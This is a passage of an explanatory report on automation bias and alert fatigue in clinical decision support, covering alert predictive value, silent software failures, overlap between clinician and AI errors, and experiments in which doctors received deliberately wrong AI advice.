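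The appropriate amount of checking for a reliable system may be quite low. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises engineering models of monitoring, which assume that people look at information according to its expected value and the time and effort needed to get it. On that view, someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be using their time well and will still miss its rare failures.

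Alberdi and colleagues also describe how software can make people miss things even when they don't trust it too much. They studied tools that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. The tools helped some radiologists with some cases and led others into errors, including people who said they distrusted the software. A radiologist might search an image less thoroughly because dismissing false marks had taken up the time. Another, who would once have recalled a woman with a borderline finding, might wait to see whether the tool marked it too. Training people to trust the software less would not obviously fix either problem.

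Sources disagree about how well trust in a tool predicts its use. Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which stated trust strongly predicted how often people used a tool, whereas slides published by the National Academies describe the correlation between trust and dependence as often low. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors check the software should therefore observe them rather than ask how much they trust it.

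### Why most alerts are wrong

People can check a system too little because it works well, but clinicians also ignore alerts because so many are wrong.

Suppose that doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 10 are hazardous. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the hazardous orders, and a specificity of 90%, which means that it shows no alert for 90% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 hazardous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Doctors see 108 alerts, of which 9 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, here about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are hazardous:

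positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The software gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 orders, so a vendor could truthfully describe it as 90% accurate. Most of its alerts are still wrong, because safe orders vastly outnumber hazardous ones. If 100 of the orders were hazardous, half the alerts would be correct. If only one order were hazardous, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be correct. The same rule can therefore work well in a specialist clinic, where many patients are at risk, but be a nuisance on a general ward.

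Raising the threshold for showing an alert, for example by displaying only the most severe interactions, removes false alerts. It also removes true ones, because the software rates some hazardous orders no worse than many safe ones. The invented figures below show one tool at four thresholds, again with 10 hazards in 1,000 orders.

| Threshold | Hazards flagged | Hazards missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
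|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 297 | 3% |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| High | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26% |
| Very high | 4 | 6 | 5 | 44% |

At the highest threshold, the tool misses more hazards than it finds, and most of its alerts are still wrong. To avoid this trade-off, the software must get better at telling hazardous orders from safe ones, perhaps by using the patient's kidney function or the timing of the doses. For half the alerts to be correct while the tool still flags nine hazards, it could raise only nine false alerts among 990 safe orders, a specificity of about 99.1%.

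At the medium threshold, 892 orders produce no alert, and 891 of them are safe. Doctors who use this software learn that an alert is probably wrong and that the absence of one is almost always right. Alberdi and colleagues use "compliance" to mean acting on a warning and "reliance" to mean taking no action because no warning appeared. A doctor can easily have too little compliance and too much reliance, which is how the same person can have both alert fatigue and automation bias.

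On these figures, doctors would also stop checking the orders that produce no alert, because 892 checks at one minute each would take almost 15 hours and find at most one hazard. If the software fails silently, the 1,000 orders without an alert contain 10 hazards, so each check is about nine times as likely to find one. But the screen looks the same as before, so doctors have no reason to resume checking.

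A doctor might still notice that the alerts had stopped. Someone who writes 20 orders a day would normally see about two alerts a day, and none on about one day in ten, so a whole week without alerts would be suspicious. At the high threshold, however, well over half of days would pass without an alert. Reducing false alerts helps doctors take the remaining ones seriously, but it also makes a complete failure harder to notice. The failure of a single rule is even harder to notice, since one doctor may see that rule's alert only a few times a year.

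### When a faulty tool is worse than none

A second invented example combines reduced checking with silent failure. Without software, a clinician catches 80 of every 100 hazards. The hospital then installs a tool that flags 90. The clinician acts on all 90 but has come to depend on the tool and catches only 5 of the 10 it misses, for a total of 95. If the tool then fails silently and flags nothing, the clinician still checks as though it were working and catches only half of the 100 hazards, 30 fewer than before the hospital installed it.

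Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree: the higher it is, the harder it falls. In the example, a working tool saves 15 extra hazards per 100 and a broken one loses 30, so each broken day cancels the benefit of two working days. If *b* is the share of time for which the tool is broken, the hospital breaks even when

95 × (1 − *b*) + 50 × *b* = 80

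which gives *b* = 15 ÷ 45, or one third. A tool that is broken for less than a third of the time does more good than harm on average.

Silent faults can last a long time, so a system could exceed even the one-third limit. The Brigham's lead-test reminder for two-year-olds was faulty for 850 days. At the invented catch rates, and if it stopped completely for all that time, it would have needed 1,700 days of normal operation, more than four and a half years, to make up the loss. Even if the average recovered, the children who turned two during the fault would not have benefited from the years when the reminder worked.

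The break-even point depends heavily on how many hazards the clinician catches when the tool is broken. It would rise to one half if they caught 65 instead of 50, and fall to one fifth if they caught 20.

The example also assumes that the clinician acts on every true alert, which is unlikely if about 92% of alerts are false. Suppose that alert fatigue reduces the share of true alerts heeded to *h*, and that the clinician misses the hazard whenever they ignore a true alert. The pair then catch 90 × *h* hazards through alerts and 5 without them. They match the unaided clinician when

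90 × *h* + 5 = 80

so *h* is about 83%. If clinicians ignore more than one true alert in six, they catch fewer hazards than they did without the tool, even if it never breaks. It is perhaps too harsh to assume that every ignored alert means a missed hazard, because a doctor can dismiss a warning and still spot the danger. If they spot half of these hazards, the break-even point falls to about 67%.

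Fatigue also means that a hospital can tolerate fewer faults. If clinicians heed 90% of true alerts, they catch 86 hazards while the tool works, only 6 more than they would without it. The tool can then be broken for no more than one sixth of the time, half the previous limit.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* summarises research suggesting that people may continue to depend on an automated aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. That threshold comes from studies outside medicine and doesn't correspond directly to any of the percentages above, but the finding counts against the idea that people always adjust their checking to a system's reliability.

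### Two checks that miss the same cases

Hospitals often think of decision support as a second check, but how much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose a clinician who misses 20% of hazards and a tool that misses 10% both check every case, and a hazard escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 2% of hazards escape (10% of 20%). If the clinician also misses every hazard the tool misses, 10% escape, and the clinician adds nothing to the tool.

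Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for this arrangement:

share missed by both = (clinician's miss rate × tool's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the clinician and the tool tend to struggle with the same cases. It is zero in the independent example and 8 percentage points when the misses fall on the same cases. It can be negative if the tool is particularly good at the cases that people find hard. A hospital might therefore do better with the less accurate of two tools. For example, if a tool misses 20% of hazards but the clinician would catch all of those, together they miss none.

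Engineers have long doubted that it is safe to assume failures are independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call this assumption unrealistic for redundant software. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than chance would explain. Some inputs are harder than others, and the same is true of patients. Amoei and colleagues mention a study in which the breast lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

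The preprint by Amoei and colleagues concerns large language models, the text-generating software that some hospitals now use for second opinions. There is some reason to expect a model's errors to differ from a doctor's, because doctors get tired and models can invent references. But a model trained on medical writing may also have learned doctors' mistakes. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital use its own cases to measure how often its doctors and the model make the same errors before adopting it.

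In the audit, clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators then give a fixed version of the model the same information and compare both answers with a standard chosen in advance. They sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. The number of cases where only the clinician is wrong shows how many errors the model might prevent, and the number where only the model is wrong shows how many it might introduce. Evaluators must then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because the offline comparison cannot show whether they would accept a good correction or resist a bad one.

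The preprint reports no such measurements, but it gives an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of them, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is 2.1 times that. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2. They know of no published audit in which a hospital has compared its unaided clinicians with a fixed language model in this way.

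The proposed ratio is a questionable basis for rejecting a model. In the example, the model is right in 84% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong (8 of every 9.5). With independent errors the figure would be 92.5%, but a tool that could correct 84% of a doctor's errors would still be useful. The decision to adopt it should depend more on whether doctors would accept those corrections and resist the model's own mistakes. The ratio would not decide the matter alone, because Amoei and colleagues set separate conditions for accuracy, harm from the model's errors and clinicians' independent judgement.

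The test would also require a very large number of cases. In 1,000 cases, a clinician and model with independent errors would both be wrong about seven times, too few to distinguish a ratio of 1.0 from one of 1.2. By the preprint's calculation, such a pair would pass only 3% of audits of that size and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. Few hospitals could have experts establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients and then repeat the work after each major update.

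A clinician and a model can also stop being independent once they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the language model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Such agreement reassures the clinician without providing a second check. Clinicians can be influenced in the same way, so Amoei and colleagues want them to record their judgement before they see the model's. Strigini and colleagues discuss a similar rule for mammograms but doubt that radiologists would follow it, since looking at the image and the computer's marks together is quicker.

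### Assumptions that change the answer

Error overlap also casts doubt on the break-even calculation. In that example, the clinician caught only half the hazards that the working tool missed, which was attributed to reduced checking. But the tool might instead miss the hardest cases, which the clinician would have struggled with anyway. If that were the whole explanation, the clinician would go back to catching 80 hazards per 100 during a silent failure, not 50, and the tool would never do worse than no tool. Both explanations give 95 catches per 100 while the tool works, so researchers have to give people the same cases with and without the software to tell them apart.

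A single catch rate is also a simplification. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment in which people chose manoeuvres with the help of an automated adviser, participants followed its recommendation 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants doing hard tasks asked for automated help more often and were more influenced by it. If clinicians behave similarly, they will rely on the software most where they are least able to judge its answer.

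Bainbridge's argument raises a different problem, because clinicians who have used the tool for ten years may no longer catch 80 hazards without it. Suppose that lack of practice has reduced the figure to 65. The tool could then be broken for up to two thirds of the time, rather than one third, before switching it off would catch more hazards. It would appear more valuable only because it had made its users less capable. A hospital that wants to know whether the software has improved care therefore needs a measurement from before it was installed.

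These theories imply that checking will decline as reliability rises, but they don't predict whether a particular group of doctors will catch 20% or 70% of the hazards that a broken tool leaves unflagged, and the break-even point is very different at those two rates. Even a measured rate may not apply elsewhere. Strigini and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of women in breast screening have cancer, whereas a trial of a detection tool included a much higher proportion to keep the trial reasonably short. Radiologists who expect to find cancer in many images may search them more carefully than they would on an ordinary working day.

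## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Researchers usually measure how many of a faulty tool's errors clinicians catch by deliberately giving them wrong advice. If doctors do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, part of the difference comes from losing the help of correct advice, not from being harmed by wrong advice. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with unaided doctors, which several prominent experiments lack.

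### Early warnings from medical imaging

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, and very experienced radiologists did so 45.5% of the time.

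In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The clinicians' accuracy fell from its baseline to 61.7%, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. This drop indicates that the biased model did harm and didn't merely fail to help. When the researchers added visual explanations of the predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jabbour's team concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

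### Language models with planted errors

More recent experiments use large language models, which can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references.

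Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the inserted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the doctors' leading diagnosis was also lower with the inserted errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

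These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the gap was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so its results can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of help from good advice.

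Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical*, found a much larger effect among doctors early in their training. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast cases, five benign, five malignant and five in between. Each case described mammogram or ultrasound findings in text, without images, and two breast radiologists checked it and agreed on the correct answer. Each case had two versions. One included an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the findings, and the other included an estimate that differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a wrong interpretation to match.

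Twenty radiology residents (trainee radiologists) each saw one version of every case, so about half the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or another scan, in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 answers) to 48% (12 of 25). Such errors could delay a cancer diagnosis. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

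The fall from 92% to 48% probably overstates the harm. Even with a correct estimate, the junior residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right diagnostic category, so many of them may have chosen the right next step because the AI's estimate suggested it. Without any estimate, they might have scored well below 92%, but this study also had no group without advice to test that.

Some evidence suggests that wrong advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, in which few of the 225 physicians realised that someone had deliberately steered the AI's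 advice towards harmful choices.

### When the doctor would have been wrong anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this using a commercial assistant's own errors rather than planted ones. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The assistant, also built on language models, listened and proposed diagnoses and further questions. A computer decided at random whether the doctor could see these proposals. When the doctor couldn't, the assistant still made them, and the researchers kept them for comparison.

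The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. In those consultations, doctors who could see the suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who could not see it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the results are compatible with seeing the wrong suggestion having a large effect or none.

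The published counts allow the same comparison for correct suggestions:

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when shown | Matched it when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

In these unadjusted figures, seeing a suggestion increased agreement by almost the same amount whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but doctors showed no sign of knowing which suggestions deserved more weight. The assistant still helped on balance, because it was right more often than wrong. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

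The 40% figure is a measured example of the overlap between human and machine errors that Strigini and colleagues described. The assistant's design may have increased the overlap, because its input was only the conversation, not the written case. If a doctor never asked about a crucial symptom, the assistant usually had no information about it either. Software that depends on the doctor's questions is therefore a weak check on whether the doctor asked the right ones.

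Counting every match with wrong advice as automation bias, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did, overstates the bias. In Madrid, 29 errors matched the software's wrong suggestions, but the doctors would probably have made about 20 of them without seeing those suggestions.

The comparison favored the assistant in one respect, because doctors in both groups had to work without reference books or other outside help. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Neither point explains the 40% figure, because it comes from doctors who could not see the assistant's suggestions.

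### Dangerous doses stopped, and safe ones too

Doctors were much better at catching errors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used a simulated intensive-care room in London, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. After assessing a patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw the doses an AI system recommended and could choose again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

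The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system, and for two of the six patients they recommended extreme under- or overdoses. Doctors stopped 83% of these unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it also counts doctors who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected it, but the experiment did not test that.

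Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, and safe recommendations would be far more common in a real hospital. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, a lower positive predictive value than the irritating drug alerts had in the earlier example.

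The 287 refusals were not necessarily all mistakes, because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis. The doctors' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information, and a doctor who refuses a safe dose may give another safe one. But a hospital that knows only that its staff stop 83% of dangerous advice cannot tell whether they are good at recognising danger or refuse a lot of advice, safe or not.

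Unsafe advice may also influence doctors who refuse it. Participants changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors would normally give, so the larger shift does not mean that doctors trusted them more. The researchers also measured how far each doctor moved towards the AI's dose, as a fraction of the gap between that dose and the doctor's first one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

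Colleagues can also weaken the check. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed a dangerous dose they had decided to stop.

### How much experience protects

In most of these experiments, experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better, but how much better varies widely. Wrong estimates had almost no effect on the advanced residents tested by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, whereas very experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammogram experiment gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The form of the cases may explain much of the difference. A written report already lists the features of a lump, so a trained reader can apply the textbook rule and ignore a percentage that doesn't fit. With an image, the reader first has to decide what is there, and a suggestion can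 influence that decision.

Advanced residents also had less confidence in wrong estimates than junior residents did, with median ratings of 1 and 3 on a five-point scale. The junior residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 4, so they had some sense of which estimates were wrong, but they apparently lacked the knowledge to act on it.

In the London simulation, doctors with at least five years of intensive-care experience stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and those with less stopped 79%, a gap that could easily be chance. They differed more clearly in how often they asked for a second opinion, which junior doctors did in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. If those requests count as catches, juniors caught 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Junior doctors may therefore be as safe as senior ones when they have someone to call, but perhaps not when they work alone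 at night.

The doctors who need advice most may also be the most vulnerable when it is wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues estimated that the assistant raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points among the quarter of doctors who did worst without it, and made no clear difference to the best quarter. Similarly, accuracy rose by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 7.7 points on the easiest. Both results need caution because the researchers classified doctors and cases by the results of consultations without the assistant. A doctor who was merely unlucky in those consultations would look weak and then seem to improve with the assistant. Chance could also explain the loss on easy cases.

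DHInsights, a health-technology news site, describes experiments by a researcher named Viñas in which doctors appeared no better than laypeople at identifying an AI's classification errors. In one experiment, doctors failed to realise that a treatment did not work at all, even when they saw that patients had not healed. Viñas attributes this partly to a "causal illusion", a belief that two events are causally connected when they are not. If that is right, doctors will not necessarily learn to distrust a faulty tool by seeing how their patients fare.

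### Do explanations help?

Hospitals and developers have several ideas for helping clinicians reject wrong advice. A good remedy would do this without also making them ignore correct advice, but few experiments measure both effects.

Explanations are the most popular idea for helping clinicians catch wrong advice, but they have the weakest results. The visual explanations in the Jabbour experiment made no significant difference. In the London simulation, the AI screen displayed four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. These 19 looked at the AI screen about 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose from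 the number itself.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes an experiment in which physicians answered a case, answered again after seeing a language model's output, and answered a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the output was biased, their second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise (the odds ratio for the third attempt is 54, with a confidence interval from 7 to 6,921), so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. The physicians also tended to rate biased output neutrally or negatively. Like the junior radiology residents, they seem to have had doubts that did not lead them to the right answer.

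DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which adding an explanation could do more harm than good in some situations. An explanation of a wrong answer usually gives reasons to believe it. This helps readers who can find the flaw in those reasons, but may persuade others.

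### Showing how far to trust the advice

A confidence display tells the clinician how likely the advice is to be right. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of such a display. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Half the doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, and the display showed their average.

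Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best experimental result for any of the remedies, but the abstract does not give separate scores for correct and wrong advice. The doctors may have rejected more wrong advice while using correct advice just as often, or they may have rejected more of both and still gained because half the recommendations were wrong. Rejecting more of both could lower accuracy in a hospital where nearly all the advice is correct. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the signals together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

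The way the researchers created the errors probably made the signals look more reliable than they are. They altered ChatGPT's advice but, as far as the abstract shows, not the three models that rated it, so those models could check the altered advice against what they had learned. Mistakes that a language model makes on its own may be harder for other models to catch, because models trained on similar text may share them. A fairer test would use the advising model's own mistakes, as the Madrid experiment did.

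### Judging first

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the software's can compare the two. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a teaching framework that requires trainees to explain their reasoning before they look at the AI's output. One objection is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it and reject good advice.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that committing to an answer first stopped physicians from using good advice. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either read advice from GPT-4 or asked it questions, and could then change their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient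 and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

The experiment could not show whether judging first protects against bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and included no group that saw the advice first. The London doctors also chose their doses before seeing the AI's, yet let through 17% of the unsafe recommendations. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether they would have let through more if they had seen the AI's doses first. Judging first is sensible and seems to lose little of the benefit of good advice, but these experiments do not establish that it prevents errors.

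Goh and colleagues also found a change between model versions that could become a silent malfunction. The patient in their study needed aspirin and immediate referral to an emergency department. GPT-4 gave consistent advice throughout the study period in 2023. When the researchers repeated the prompts on versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, those versions sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days instead. The same physicians could have done worse with the newer versions if they had been equally willing to change their minds.

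### Reminders, training and second opinions

A general instruction to check seems to help little. The students tested by Lyell and colleagues had one and still missed most of the dangerous orders when no warning appeared. The London doctors had a more specific prompt. Researchers asked them whether they would stop each recommendation, which most ordering screens don't ask. The question may have contributed both to the high rate at which doctors stopped unsafe doses and to their refusal of 29% of safe doses, but its effect is unknown because every doctor was asked it.

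The doctors in Qazi's trial lost 14 points despite being trained in the use of AI. The training may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have lost more, but the trial included none. The results for the radiology residents suggest that knowledge of the medical subject matters more than knowledge of the software. But the researchers could not randomize seniority, and the advanced group differed in years of general experience as well as in breast training.

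Access to a second opinion has a modest advantage over the other remedies because Festor and colleagues measured how doctors used it after both safe and unsafe advice. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe recommendation and in 36% after a safe one. Requests therefore rose after unsafe advice, but they remained frequent after safe advice, so a busy unit would have to find senior staff to answer many unnecessary calls.

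### How the experimental conditions affect the results

Wrong advice is far more common in these experiments than hospitals would tolerate. About half the recommendations were wrong for the affected group in Qazi's trial and for the radiology residents, and a third were unsafe in the London simulation. Researchers plant this many errors because they would need thousands of cases to get enough of them at a realistic rate. A participant who meets several errors in an hour is likely to become warier, so clinicians probably catch a larger share of errors in an experiment than they would at work. Dratsch's and Festor's teams tried to limit this by starting with correct advice, but a few correct recommendations cannot have the same effect on clinicians as years of them.

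Frequent errors may increase wariness less than it seems, because few participants in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues mentioned the sharp drop in their system's accuracy. People who don't notice such a change have little reason to start checking more.

The frequent errors in these experiments also exaggerate how much wrong advice lowers average accuracy. The junior radiology residents were 32 percentage points less accurate when the estimate was wrong than when it was correct. That lowers their average accuracy by 16 points if half the estimates are wrong, but by only about a third of a point if one in 100 is. The experiments may therefore overestimate both how well clinicians will handle a particular error and how much errors will reduce accuracy across all patients. During a silent malfunction, though, the software may be wrong about every patient of a certain kind,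 and the 32-point drop is the relevant figure for those patients.

Volunteers probably take more care than usual when they know that researchers are watching, and in the London simulation a researcher sat in the room and recorded the answers. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively in patients, which is more warning than an installed product normally carries. They had no time limit, whereas ordinary time pressure is likely to compound automation bias, according to an editorial that accompanied the Jabbour study. All these conditions would raise the catch rate. The absence of a real patient would lower it, because an unsure doctor has less reason to spend another ten minutes looking for the answer.

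Artificial cases remove many of the clues that expose mistakes. A doctor in a real clinic can order a blood test, phone a relative or check whether the patient has improved after an hour. The Madrid doctors could not request laboratory tests or scans, and the London doctors could adjust only two treatments. Experiments may therefore underestimate how many errors clinicians would eventually catch.

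The choice of errors has the opposite effect. Researchers need errors that experts will agree are wrong, so they tend to plant large ones, such as an extreme drug dose or a cancer risk wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have raised the stopping rate. The faulty QRISK2 calculator made mostly small errors, which were much harder for doctors to notice.

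Older evidence about electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity on which machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis, gives some idea of how often clinicians accept wrong advice outside such simulations. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted the machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. The acceptance rate is closer to the 17% of unsafe doses that doctors let through in London than to the majority of wrong ratings in the 2023 mammogram experiment. However, electrocardiograms are a favourable case for catching errors, because the evidence is printed on the same sheet as the machine's diagnosis and most doctors have learned to read it.

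## Hospital records of alert overrides, false alarms and lost skill

Hospital software logs the alerts it generates and what users do next. Unlike the experiments, these logs cover ordinary working days, when nobody plants errors or watches the doctors. But they rarely record whether an alert was correct. For example, a log can show that a doctor dismissed a warning about an antibiotic, but usually not whether the antibiotic was dangerous for that patient.

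### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Between January and June 2023, Mayo Clinic hospitals generated 51.1 million alert events. More than nine in ten were passive or never appeared on a screen. About 3.7 million were interruptive alerts, which open a window that users must respond to before continuing. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) studied overrides of these alerts, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75%.

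The most frequent alert reminded staff to verify which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task at Mayo, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. A doctor who closed the window may have been leaving the task to the pharmacist. Nurses overrode 98% of the alerts that prompted them to arrange a suicide assessment. A diagnosis such as depression in the patient's problem list could trigger this alert, even if the patient had come in for something else. An alert about blood transfusions required paperwork that staff could not yet complete.

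Mayo's panel of more than thirty experts attributed these overrides to design, workflow and regulation. Four of the eight most overridden alerts whose numbers were steady existed because of regulatory requirements, so the hospital could not easily switch them off.

The other three of the eleven alerts had recently surged. One of them warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. It rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost a tenth of all overrides. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software, although the surge looks like a broken rule on a graph. Hospital policy had changed instead. At about that time, Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19 and began to require masks only around high-risk patients, such as those with weakened immune systems.

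Interviews provided more of the explanation. Mayo first designed the alert to give infection-control administrators a list of patients to review, then changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors. Nurses at the affected site thought this work was outside their role, and many were new to the job. Al Wahsh's team recommended sending the alert silently, and only to the administrators.

The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the timing and on what people at one site remembered. The team reports no alert counts from after a redesign, which would have tested the explanation. They also did not check patients' charts, so some overridden alerts may have been correct, and some patients may have been under the wrong precautions.

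Many interruptions have nothing to do with a patient's treatment. Chien, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *A novel method to retrieve alerts*, collected 1.6 million interruptive alerts from a hospital in Taipei over about seven months. Two physicians sorted the 100 most common kinds, which made up 97% of the total, and classed 80% of those alerts as administrative. The most frequent alert asked users to confirm a cancellation and warned that their work would not be saved without the patient's insurance card. The next most frequent reported a problem with the card reader. Warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions together made up 1.6%, and interaction warnings alone made up 0.1%. Doctors at this hospital saw warnings about dangerous drug combinations in the same kind of pop-up window as printer faults, which were far more common.

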